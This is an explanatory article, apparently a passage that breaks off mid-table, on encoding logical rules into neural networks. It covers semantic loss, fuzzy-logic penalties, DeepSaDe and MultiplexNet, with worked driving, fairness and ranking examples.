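# Encoding logical rules into neural networks for safer and fairer outputs

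## Logical rules on a network's output: the basic ideas

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a camera image or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a decision, and training sets the weights from examples. Engineers who know a rule that the output should follow can write it as a logical formula and build it into the network or its training. For example, a carmaker may want a system that never moves off at a red light, and a bank may want one that never lends to people without income. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) surveyed this work in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* and found three motives for it: better performance, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance with the rule. The guarantee matters most for safety, but many of the methods do not provide it.

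The survey defines the problem in terms of inputs and outputs, each with a range of possible values, and examples, some of which may be incompletely labelled. The problem also includes a finite set of formulas, the rules or constraints, that specify which outputs make sense for each input.

### Why examples are not enough

A classification network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each label, which users read as a probability. A cut-off, usually one half, turns each number into true or false. Other networks output real numbers without these limits, such as a speed, a house price or a blood test result. Rules can restrict both kinds of output.

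Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are, on average, from the correct answers. If every example obeys a rule, a network that reproduced the data perfectly would obey it too. Real networks only come close, and a small error that breaks the rule adds no more to the loss than an equally small one that doesn't. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of medical records, in which a patient's maximum haemoglobin must be at least as high as the minimum. If the true maximum is 14.1 and the true minimum is 14.0, but the network outputs a maximum of 14.0 and a minimum of 14.1, each number is off by only 0.1 and the record is impossible.

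Networks often break rules that all their training data obey. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, trained five generative models, which are networks that produce artificial rows of a data table. For two of the datasets, one on cervical cancer risk and one on house sales, they wrote the rules by hand and kept only those that every real row obeyed. Between 17% and 79% of the artificial medical rows, depending on the model, broke at least one of the twelve rules. For the house sales, every artificial row from all five models broke at least one of the thirteen rules. These figures include rows that broke only one rule, so they do not mean that most rules failed most of the time.

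### One rule and its four cases

Suppose a driving network has two outputs, R for "the light is red" and G for "go". The rule "if the light is red, do not go" is written R → ¬G ("R implies not G"). This is a propositional formula, which is built from true-or-false statements using "and", "or", "not" and "implies". An assignment makes each statement either true or false, so two statements have four possible assignments. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true.

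| R (red light) | G (go) | R implies not G |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | **false: forbidden** |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

An implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So when R is false, the rule holds whatever the car does, and a car that stands still at a green light obeys it.

The same rule in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is "(not R) or (not G)". A DNF formula joins alternatives with "or", and each alternative is one or more conditions joined by "and". Here each alternative has only one condition. An output satisfies the formula if it meets every condition in at least one alternative. Conditions can also be inequalities between numbers. For example, one of Stoian and Giunchiglia's rules about houses requires the price to be above $400,000 in zip codes 98004 and 98005. In DNF, this becomes "the zip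 code is neither 98004 nor 98005, or the price is above $400,000".

DNF is convenient because each alternative describes one complete way of complying. However, some rules need exponentially many alternatives, as Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023) point out in *DeepSaDe*. A rule that requires both "A or B" and "C or D" expands into four alternatives (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), and a rule with twenty such pairs expands into over a million.

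### Soft or hard, in training or at inference

A soft constraint penalises violations or makes them less likely, but still allows them. It is usually imposed through a penalty during training. Goyal and colleagues describe a common form, in which training minimises (1 − w) × prediction loss + w × penalty, where the weight w sets how much the rule counts relative to the examples. Semantic loss, the best-known penalty of this type, grows as the network gives more probability to forbidden assignments. A hard constraint is built into the way the network produces its outputs, so every output satisfies it.

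Ordinary tests can fail to reveal the practical difference. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to sort songs into five genres under the rule that a Beatles song must be classified as rock or pop. With semantic loss, 99.97% of predictions satisfied the rule. The researchers then used verification software to search for small changes to the description of each song in the data that would make the network break the rule. It found such a change for 42% of the songs. Some of the altered descriptions may not match any song that anyone would record, so the 42% figure does not predict how often the network would fail in use. But testing a finite set of inputs cannot establish that a property holds for all inputs. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020) give this as a reason to constrain the output by design in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*.

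A rule can be soft or hard, and it can act during training or at inference, when the finished network handles new inputs. All four combinations exist, though the familiar cases are penalties, which are soft and act during training, and output filters, which are hard and act at inference.

| | During training | At inference |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | a penalty in the loss | shifting probability away from forbidden outputs |
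| Hard | choosing weights that provably obey the rule | correcting or discarding forbidden outputs |

In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), Hu, Ma and colleagues built a system that can fit different cells of this table, depending on how it is used. It multiplies the network's probability for each possible answer by exp(−c(1 − r)), where r is the truth value of the rule for that answer and c expresses confidence in the rule, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the driving network gives R a probability of 0.9 and G a probability of 0.2. If the two are independent, the forbidden assignment has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. With c = 2, the adjustment cuts this to about 0.03, so the rule is a soft constraint. With c infinite, the probability becomes 0 and the constraint is hard. Hu and colleagues call the adjusted predictor the teacher and train the original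 network, the student, to imitate it while also fitting the labels. Users can run either one. The teacher applies the rule at inference, but the student only learns it in training and can still break a rule that the teacher treats as hard.

DeepSaDe, the method of Goyal and colleagues, fills the remaining cell. During training, it uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to choose last-layer weights that make the rule hold for every input within stated bounds. The finished network needs no filter, but training takes 10 to 500 times as long as with the methods they compared it with. Solving a series of soft problems with increasing penalties is a less computationally demanding way to impose a hard constraint, but according to *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), this converges only under suitable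 conditions.

The simplest hard method at inference is to discard outputs that break the rules and generate new ones. Stoian and Giunchiglia tried this with the house-sales generators, which broke the rules every time, and had no usable row after 24 hours. A constraint layer avoids the wait by turning any raw output into one that follows the rules, as a final step. In the driving example, it could set G to false whenever R is true. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same layer in two ways. They either put it inside the network during training, so that the weights adapted to the correction, or added it after training as a guardrail. The guardrail is useful when the model's owner cannot access its internals. Both versions guarantee the rule, and both improved the artificial data to some degree.

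### Rules about one prediction and rules about several people

"R implies not G" is a rule on a single output, and it excludes the same combination whatever the camera shows. Other rules tie the output to the input. In one of Goyal and colleagues' tests, a person with a salary below $5,000 and no credit history must not get a loan, so the rule forbids approval for some applicants but not for others. Anyone can check either kind of rule one prediction at a time, because the formula mentions nothing beyond a single input and its output.

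Some rules constrain a single prediction, but many fairness rules relate several predictions to each other. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) illustrates the difference with two loan rules. Testing "a person with no income should be denied a loan" takes one run of the model. To test that an applicant whom the model has refused stays refused after a drop in income, the tester must run the model twice and compare the results. Individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment, also involves comparing decisions. If a bank approves one applicant and refuses another who differs only in race, each decision may look reasonable alone, and the violation appears only when the two are compared. Rules about whole groups need more data still. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups,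 and measuring those rates takes a set of decisions from each group.

A filter that checks applicants one at a time cannot detect such violations. One remedy, used in *CertiFair* (2022), is to combine copies of the network into a product network that takes a pair of people as its input. A rule about pairs then becomes an ordinary rule linking input and output, which standard verification tools can check. Another remedy is to choose an architecture in which the relation holds for all inputs. Goyal and colleagues cite networks that are monotonic by construction, meaning that raising a chosen input, such as income, can never lower the output. These remedies work for rules about pairs, but no property of the network alone can guarantee equal rates across groups, because those rates also depend on who applies.

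### Satisfying a rule and being right

The satisfaction rate, also called consistency or constraint accuracy, is the share of test predictions that satisfy the rule. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the correct answer. A driving system that always answers "stop" has a satisfaction rate of 100%, since G is never true, but if the car should go in 60 of 100 scenes, the system is wrong in all 60.

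A ranking task in Goyal and colleagues' experiments shows how much the two measures can differ. The network was given a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict how the same person ranked four others. It gave sixteen yes-or-no answers, one for each pairing of a sushi with a place, and the rule required the answers to form a ranking, with one sushi in each place.

| Method | Rule satisfied | Single answers correct | Whole ranking correct |
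|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.04% | 75.7% | 0.01% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 63.2% | 4.1% |
| DeepSaDe | 100% | 67.2% | 11.1% |

A correct ranking has four "yes" answers and twelve "no" answers, so a network that always outputs "no" gets 75% of single answers right but never produces a ranking. The plain network did hardly better. The network with semantic loss always satisfied the rule, but its rankings were right only about 4.2% of the time, the same as random guessing, since four items have 24 possible orders. This low accuracy is partly due to the penalty's weight, which Goyal and colleagues chose to minimise violations. A lighter penalty would have traded some compliance for accuracy. DeepSaDe was more accurate under the same rule, so compliance alone does not reduce accuracy to chance.

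The car can also run a red light without breaking the driving rule, because R is the network's own output and not the actual colour of the light. If the network fails to recognise a red light, it can set R to false and G to true, which the third row of the truth table allows. Goyal and colleagues left such cases out of their experiments because their rules need inputs with a known meaning, such as a salary, and finding a moving object among pixels is itself a prediction that can be wrong.

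### Early history

The idea of building rules into neural networks is older than deep learning. In 1989 Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell presented KBANN, a system that built a network from a set of rules. As Giunchiglia and colleagues describe it, supporting facts became input neurons, intermediate conclusions became hidden neurons and final conclusions became output neurons, and training then refined the network. The rules linked inputs to classes, and many were available because experts still built many classifiers by hand. CIL²P, a successor from 1999, could also handle circular rules, which KBANN could not. In *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (2021), Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues sorted work in the field by whether the knowledge changes the input data, the loss or the structure of the network. They warned that a penalty in the loss may not suit safety-critical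 uses that need complete compliance.

The teacher-student method of Hu and colleagues has a mixed record. They tested it mainly on sentiment analysis, deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative, with the rule that in "A but B" sentences the part after "but" decides. They reported substantial gains in 2016. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the comparison, averaging over far more random starting points than was customary, and found the distilled rule ineffective. ELMo, a method that represents each word according to its context, did significantly better without any rule. This result concerns accuracy, where a better network may learn from text what a rule would add, and does not rule out using rules to guarantee compliance.

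## Semantic loss: a training penalty for breaking a rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced semantic loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. It is a penalty that engineers can multiply by a weight w and add to any existing training loss.

### The probability of obeying the rule

Suppose each output of the network is the bias of a coin, and someone tosses all the coins once. The result is an assignment, which either satisfies the rule or doesn't. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it does. For a rule α and outputs p₁ to pₙ,

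L(α, p) = −log Σ [ ∏ pᵢ × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over all assignments that satisfy α, the first product covers the statements that are true in the assignment, and the second covers those that are false. Xu and colleagues fix the loss only up to a constant factor, which the weight w can absorb.

For example, a network trained with the driving rule "R implies not G" might output p(R) = 0.9 for a red light and p(G) = 0.3 for going.

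| R | G | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | no |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | yes |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | yes |

The allowed rows add up to 0.73, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.315.

Training adjusts the network in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss's slopes matter more than its value. Here the loss is −ln(1 − p(R)p(G)). With p(R) = 0.9 and p(G) = 0.3, its slope is 0.9/0.73 ≈ 1.23 in p(G) and 0.3/0.73 ≈ 0.41 in p(R). The penalty therefore pushes p(G) down three times as hard as p(R), which is roughly what the carmaker wants. But lowering p(R) also reduces the loss without making the car safer. If p(R) fell to 0.1 and p(G) stayed at 0.3, the loss would drop to 0.03. The push on each output is proportional to the other output, so the push on p(R) is stronger when p(G)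 is the larger of the two. With p(R) = 0.6 and p(G) = 0.9, the slope is 1.96 in p(R) and 1.30 in p(G), so the easiest way to lower the penalty is to stop detecting the red light. The ordinary prediction loss counteracts this, but only on images with a label for the light.

The value of the loss is also a poor measure of compliance. The network above, with outputs 0.9 and 0.3, obeys the rule when a cut-off of 0.5 turns its outputs into "red" and "don't go". A network with 0.51 for both has a slightly lower loss, about 0.301, but breaks the rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the related objection that a loss of 0.31 does not by itself show whether a model does well or badly relative to its data. Papers on semantic loss therefore usually report the satisfaction rate separately.

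### Why this formula

Xu and colleagues derived the formula from a list of axioms. One of them, monotonicity, requires that a stricter rule never has a lower loss. "Never go" is stricter than the driving rule, and its loss for the same outputs is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357, compared with 0.315 for the driving rule. If two rules allow exactly the same assignments, each is at least as strict as the other, so their losses must be equal. An engineer can therefore write a rule in any equivalent form without changing the training.

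Under the identity axiom, an output whose values are all exactly 0 or 1 has zero loss against the formula that describes that assignment. Together with monotonicity, this means that every such output that obeys the rule has zero loss. Another axiom says that if the rule is just the statement G, the loss is proportional to −log p(G), the usual cross-entropy loss for a label. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses this connection to cross-entropy to treat the next-word training of language models as a special case of semantic loss.

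Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies all their axioms. One axiom requires the combined loss for two rules about separate outputs to equal the sum of their individual losses, which is the multiplication rule for independent events in logarithmic form. The proof therefore shows that the formula follows if the outputs are independent, but not that they should be. Researchers have since argued at length about whether they should.

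### From a formula to a circuit

Adding up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments is called weighted model counting. For two outputs, the assignments fit in a four-row table, but n outputs have 2ⁿ assignments. A 4-by-4 grid has 24 connections between neighbouring points, so a network that marks each connection as used or unused has almost 17 million possible outputs.

Compiling the formula into a circuit solves this. The circuit is a graph of "and" and "or" gates that computes probabilities from the bottom up. For the driving rule, this works as follows.

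1. Start with "(not R) or (not G)". Replacing "or" with addition gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, which is too high, because it counts the case where both are false twice.
2. Rewrite the formula so that no assignment satisfies two alternatives: "(not R) or (R and not G)". A circuit with this property is called deterministic.
3. Make sure that the parts joined by each "and" share no statement, so that their probabilities multiply. This property is called decomposability. Without it, "R and R" would give 0.81 instead of 0.9.
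4. Replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. The result is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73.

A second pass from the top down computes all the slopes. Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. For the rule that exactly one of n classes is true, this reduces the work from about n² steps to about n.

Compilation only partly removes the difficulty. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024), a review whose authors include two of the method's inventors, notes that the counting problem is #P-hard, so no efficient method for all formulas is known or expected. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the rule. But practical rules tend to repeat subproblems, and the circuit needs to store each one only once.

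### Penalties from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic avoids the counting by replacing "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. In Probabilistic Soft Logic, one such system, "not a" is 1 − a, "a or b" is the smaller of a + b and 1, and "a and b" is the larger of a + b − 1 and 0. This takes little compute even for long formulas, but the result depends on how the rule is written.

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) has the same weakness, although its numbers measure violation and have no upper limit. It turns "t is at most u" into a penalty of max(t − u, 0), "and" into a sum and "or" into a product. The penalty is zero exactly when the constraint holds. We can apply it to the driving rule by reading "not R" as "p(R) is at most 0", which has a penalty of 0.9, and "R" as "p(R) is above 0", which has none. The same goes for G.

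The rule's short form, "(not R) or (not G)", gives a penalty of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Listing the three allowed rows of the truth table instead gives "(R and not G) or (not R and G) or (not R and not G)". This form allows the same outputs, but its penalty is 0.3 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 0.324.

| How the rule is written | Soft-logic truth value | DL2 penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (not R) or (not G) | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.315 |
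| the three allowed rows | 0.6 | 0.324 | 0.315 |

Even writing the rule twice, joined by "and", doubles the DL2 penalty. All these versions are satisfied by the same outputs, but they differ in how strongly they push on each output. In the short form, the push against going is three times as strong as the push against the red light, compared with only about twice as strong in the long form.

Soft logic can also give no training signal. With p(R) = 0.6 and p(G) = 0.3, "(not R) or (not G)" has a truth value of 1, so the slope is zero, although the forbidden combination still has a probability of 0.18. Xu and colleagues had this kind of problem when they compared their own loss with two soft-logic versions of the exactly-one rule. One version always gave the value 1, the other stayed within 0.01 of it, and tuning did not make either useful for training.

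Unlike semantic loss, which covers only true-or-false statements, DL2 can handle comparisons between real numbers, such as a rule that a picture of a car must score higher for "truck" than for "dog". It also works for networks that predict quantities. In one test, Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict distances in a graph from logical rules alone, without giving it any correct answers. Its mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.0895 of a network trained on the answers.

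DL2 can also search near the training examples for inputs that break a rule, and train the network on those. For the rule that small changes to an image of a digit must leave the correct class probable, this raised the satisfaction rate from 0% to 99.96% with no loss of accuracy. But accuracy on pictures of clothing fell from 92.79% to 81.10% under a rule limiting how fast the outputs may change.

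### Paths and rankings

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on two tasks in which very few of the possible outputs are valid. The first was to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its connections removed at random. The network received the two endpoints and the list of removed connections, and predicted whether each connection was part of the path. The rule required the chosen connections to form a path between the endpoints that visits no point twice. Xu and colleagues trained the network on 60% of the 1,600 examples. The second task, which Goyal and colleagues later reused, was the sushi ranking, with data from 5,000 people. Xu and colleagues used small, simple networks to isolate the effect of the penalty.

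| Task and method | Rule satisfied | Single answers correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, plain network | 6.99% | 85.91% | 5.62% |
| Paths, semantic loss | 69.89% | 83.14% | 28.51% |
| Rankings, plain network | 2.72% | 75.78% | 1.01% |
| Rankings, semantic loss | 55.28% | 72.43% | 13.59% |

The penalty made valid outputs ten to twenty times as common and fully correct outputs much more common, though it slightly reduced the accuracy of single answers. The share of valid paths rose by 63 percentage points and the share of correct paths by 23, so most of the additional valid paths were wrong. Among valid paths, the share that were correct fell from about 80% to about 41%. The rule requires a path but not the shortest one, so many outputs satisfy it but are still wrong.

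The sushi figures also show how much the weight w matters. Xu and colleagues used validation data to choose a weight of 0.25. Goyal and colleagues chose the weight to minimise violations, and got full compliance but far fewer correct rankings. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but one would expect a heavier penalty to have this effect.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) re-ran both tasks in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* and reported somewhat higher satisfaction rates, 75.2% for paths and 69.8% for rankings, with 28.5% of paths and 15.0% of rankings entirely correct. They also tested a stronger network on a harder task, finding the lowest-weight route across 12-by-12 maps from the computer game Warcraft II. There the penalty raised the share of valid paths only from 56.9% to 61.2%, so the large gains of 2018 may not carry over to bigger problems.

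### A large gain with few labels

Semantic loss requires a rule but no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues tested this on image classification with the simple rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. They kept the labels for only a few training images and applied the penalty to both labelled and unlabelled images.

| Images | Labels kept | Accuracy without → with the loss | With all labels |
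|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 78.46% → 98.38% | 99.34% → 99.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 69.45% → 86.74% | 89.87% → 89.81% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 4,000 | 77.13% → 81.79% | 90.96% → 90.92% |

Even such an empty rule helps, because it rewards the network for strongly favouring one class. Ten outputs of 0.1 each satisfy the rule with a probability of about 0.39, while one output of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 satisfy it with a probability of about 0.84. The penalty thus pushes the network to pick a class for every unlabelled image, which moves the boundary between classes away from places where many images lie.

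Much of the gain has little to do with logic. When Xu and colleagues replaced semantic loss with a standard penalty on uncertainty, which contains no rule, accuracy on the digits with 100 labeled examples was still 96.27%. But semantic loss also extends to rules such as "these connections form a path", for which they knew of no simple equivalent.

When all the training images are labelled, the gain disappears. The network fits them almost perfectly and every label already obeys the rule, so the penalty stays close to zero. For the carmaker, semantic loss therefore helps most where labels are scarce or the rule is hard to learn from examples.

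### The dispute over independence

Semantic loss treats the network's outputs as statistically independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption distorts what a network learns. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. The formula for this constraint, "(not r) or (not g)", has the same form as the driving rule.

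Suppose a lorry blocks the camera's view, and in half of such scenes the light is red. A sensible prediction gives a probability of 0.5 to "red, don't go" and 0.5 to "not red, go". Both obey the rule, so there is nothing to penalise. But a network with one output for R and one for G can only give p(R) = 0.5 and p(G) = 0.5. Semantic loss treats these as independent, so the forbidden combination, red and go, gets a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if p(R) = 0 or p(G) = 0, so it pushes the network towards certainty that the evidence does not support. At this point the loss falls equally fast whether p(R) or p(G) is lowered, so the push towards ruling out a red light, which could be deadly, is as strong as the push towards not going, which would be harmless.

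Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the effect is general. With independent outputs, the loss is zero only if the network is certain about enough statements to guarantee the rule regardless of the rest. They also show that training can get stuck. For the rule "exactly one of A and B", the only two solutions are A without B and B without A, and every route from one to the other passes through higher losses. Deleting the forbidden combination afterwards and rescaling the rest repairs the final prediction, turning p(R) = p(G) = 0.5 into one third for each allowed row, but a network trained to minimise semantic loss will already have moved towards the extremes.

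Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reject this diagnosis. They attribute the problem to a lack of negative examples, meaning inputs that break the rule. They built traffic lights from pairs of handwritten digits, with 1 for a lamp that was on and 0 for one that was off, and told the network only whether each pair obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs with both lamps on, networks with independent outputs learned to read each lamp almost perfectly. Without such pairs, the model predicted "both off" for every input. They add that the critique does not apply when semantic loss supplements an ordinary loss on labelled data.

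The second point is stronger for safety rules. Negative examples make sense when the task is to recognise violations, but a carmaker's rule is meant to hold in every scene, so no training image has "red light, go" as its correct output. The 2018 definition by Xu and colleagues also has no term for negative examples. However, labels on the light do counteract the drift towards false certainty, at least in scenes similar to the labelled ones.

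In a reply, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) used a task with both kinds of example. The network was given two digits, each a 0 or a 1, and was trained only on whether they differed. It answered correctly in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. This is a reasoning shortcut, a solution that gives the right answers while its intermediate outputs have the wrong meaning. Since the data don't show which reading is correct, a network should give each a probability of 0.5, but independent outputs cannot express that without getting the final answer wrong.

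The reply concedes that independent outputs can represent the truth when the input fully determines every statement, and that the lamp experiment worked because its data allowed only one reading. The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Independence does little harm when the camera sees everything and the labels or rules determine each statement, but it does harm when the view is blocked, which happens very often in driving.

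### Choosing among the allowed outputs

One solution is to give the network an output for every combination, so it can assign 0.5 to "red, don't go" and 0.5 to "not red, go". With n statements, this takes 2ⁿ outputs. Mixing the predictions of several independent models takes less computation, but representing every possible distribution over the combinations can still take exponentially many models. More flexibility is also not enough by itself. In experiments by van Krieken and colleagues in 2024, networks with one output per combination still ended up close to certainty when they minimised semantic loss, because the loss doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the allowed outputs.

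Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2025), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, give the training a definite target. They take the distribution that spreads probability evenly over all allowed assignments, which for the driving rule means one third for each allowed row, and penalise the network's distance from it. They measure this distance in one of two ways, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence or with the Fisher–Rao distance, which for a network that gives probability f(s) to assignment s is

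arccos( Σ √f(s) / √m ),

where the sum runs over the m allowed assignments. Semantic loss is zero for every distribution that avoids the forbidden outputs, whereas this distance is zero for only one.

On digits and clothing, again with the exactly-one rule, the new losses did slightly better than semantic loss. Their best accuracy was 98.44% against 97.78% on digits, and 88.24% against 87.81% on clothing, where the difference is within the margin of error. The losses differed more clearly when the weight was large. Accuracy then fell below 10% with semantic loss but changed little with the new losses. Mendez-Lucero and colleagues suspect this is because semantic loss has many minima and theirs has one. They reported accuracy but not satisfaction rates, so these tests don't show whether their networks obey rules more often.

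An even spread is also an odd target once the right answer is known. The Fisher–Rao distance is about 0.78 for the network with p(R) = 0.9 and p(G) = 0.3, which gives the forbidden combination a probability of 0.27. A network that is certain of "red, don't go" obeys the rule perfectly but gets a higher penalty, about 0.96. An even spread suits cases where the data cannot settle the answer, such as how to read the two digits. For those digits, van Krieken and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler version with one output per combination, and the network learned to give each reading a probability of 0.5. With independent outputs, the network learned nothing from the same loss.

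Neuro-symbolic entropy, an extension described in the 2024 review by Ahmed and colleagues, has the opposite aim. It adds a penalty for uncertainty among the allowed outputs, so that the network settles on one of them. In the 2022 re-run, this raised the satisfaction rate from 75.2% to 91.6% for paths and from 69.8% to 96.0% for rankings, and the share of correct rankings from 15.0% to 18.2%. The penalty is worthwhile if each input has one right answer that the network can work out, but in the scene with the lorry it would make the false certainty worse.

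### Where the rules come from

Recent work has left the loss largely unchanged and looked for easier ways to supply the rules. Two systems compile circuits from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how the categories in a field relate to each other. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) suggests a small weight w when the ontology may contain errors. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) includes a version that drops the independence assumption by mixing several predictors.

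*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate rules from plain English into logic, then trained networks with the resulting formulas. The formulas were often similar to those of human experts, though their quality depended on how detailed the description was. Errors in syntactically valid formulas often had little effect on the predictions. Mistakes matter less with semantic loss than with a hard constraint. If a faulty formula excludes the right answer, a hard constraint makes that answer impossible, while semantic loss only biases training against it.

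Their own example shows how easily the meaning can shift. In English, the rule is that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. The formula is "(green and clear) implies forward", which requires the car to move under those conditions instead of permitting it to. The formula also allows the car to drive through a red light.

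## MultiplexNet: building numeric rules into the output layer

Semantic loss makes violations rarer but cannot prevent them entirely, and it handles only true-or-false statements. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2022) removes both limitations. It changes the last step of a network so that the output obeys the rule, whatever numbers the earlier layers produce. The intended rules include a speed limit for a robotic arm's motor, or a requirement that self-driving cars stop completely at stop signs. Rules can combine linear inequalities between outputs, such as x + y ≥ 5, using "and", "or" and "not".

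### One branch for each way of complying

The method starts with the rule in DNF, which standard solver software can produce. Each alternative in the DNF gets its own transformation, or branch, which turns any raw output into one that meets all of that alternative's conditions.

The branches rely on a function that is never negative. Hoernle and colleagues use softplus, g(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth function that is close to 0 for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. To make an output at least b, the branch adds g(raw output) to b.

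Their example is the rule "x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −2". Suppose the raw output is 0.5, which breaks it.

1. The branch for "x ≥ 2" computes g(0.5) + 2. Since g(0.5) is about 0.97, the result is about 2.97.
2. The branch for "x ≤ −2" computes −g(−0.5) − 2. Since g(−0.5) is about 0.47, the result is about −2.47.

Softplus is positive for every input, so both branches satisfy the rule for any raw output. The result never equals 2 or −2, though it can get as close to either as fitting the data requires.

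Other conditions need only small variations. To keep x between a and b, the branch applies softplus twice, computing x = b − g(k − g(raw output)), with k = ln(eᵇ⁻ᵃ − 1). For limits of 0 and 2, a raw output of 0.5 becomes about 0.77. To make one output larger than another, the branch computes the larger one by adding a positive amount to the smaller one. In the medical records described earlier, the maximum haemoglobin would be the minimum plus a softplus term, so it could not be lower than the minimum.

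### Choosing between the branches

The training data do not state which alternative applies to each example, so the network has to work it out. Hoernle and colleagues treat the choice as a latent categorical variable, meaning an unobserved pick from a fixed list. The network gives each branch k a probability πₖ, and training minimises

L = Σ πₖ (Lₖ + ln πₖ),

where Lₖ is the ordinary loss that the output of branch k would incur. This is the form for the case in which all branches are equally likely beforehand. Up to a constant, it is the negative of a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, a standard objective for models with unobserved variables. The Lₖ term moves probability to the branch that fits best, while the ln πₖ term favours spreading it out, which discourages the network from settling on a branch too early.

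For example, suppose the correct value is 3 and the loss is half the squared error. The branch with output 2.97 has a loss of almost 0, and the branch with output −2.47 has a loss of about 15. If both have a probability of 0.5, L is about 6.8. If the first branch has a probability of 0.99, L falls to about 0.09.

The network could instead sample one branch at each training step and learn from that branch alone. But a sampled choice does not change smoothly with the weights, so the usual technique for computing slopes through a random variable fails. One substitute gives the right slopes on average but with a lot of noise, and another replaces the choice with a smooth approximation. Summing over all branches gives exact slopes without noise, but it requires one loss calculation per branch for each example, so it is practical only when there are few branches.

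The finished network must use a single branch, because averaging the outputs 2.97 and −2.47 with equal weights would give 0.25, which breaks the rule.

### Three experiments, none of them about safety

Safety motivates the paper, but none of its experiments tests it. They use artificial points, handwritten digits and photographs.

In the first experiment, the data were points in a plane that filled six rectangles. The rule required each point to lie in one of eight boxes, so it was correct but did not describe the data fully. Hoernle and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data and can then generate more. They compared MultiplexNet with the same network without the rule and with one that had a DL2 penalty. MultiplexNet fitted unseen points better at every training size, and all its reconstructions lay inside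 the boxes, while both other networks placed some outside.

However, the guarantee did not make the generated data realistic. In the 2021 preprint, Hoernle and colleagues show that generated points appeared in two boxes that contain no real data, because the program picked the box at random. If it picks all eight boxes equally often, a quarter of the generated points fall in those two. They note that the network could learn how often to use each box, but they did not implement this.

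The second experiment used sets of four images of digits that form a correct sum, such as 7 + 5 = 12, with the result always written in two digits. The network received no labels, only the rule that the sum is correct, which has 100 alternatives. An ordinary model can group similar images but cannot tell which digit each group represents, and the sums supply this information. If a network classified every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3, the true sum 3 + 3 = 06 would become 4 + 4 = 06, which is false. Classifying every image as a zero would still satisfy the rule, so the network also relies on having to reconstruct the images to keep the digits apart.

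The network labelled 97.5% of unseen digits correctly, averaged over the best five runs. Hoernle and colleagues used the best runs because the results depended heavily on the random starting weights. They chose those runs by their loss on validation data, without looking at labels. A single run could therefore do much worse.

The third experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses. Maple and oak, for example, both belong to the trees superclass. The rule required the network to give one superclass at least a stated probability, such as 95%. This allows the network to mistake a maple for an oak, but not to spread probability between trees and tractors. One of the comparison networks was custom-designed to predict the superclass first and then the class within it.

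| Network | Rule satisfied | Superclass correct | Class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.8% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
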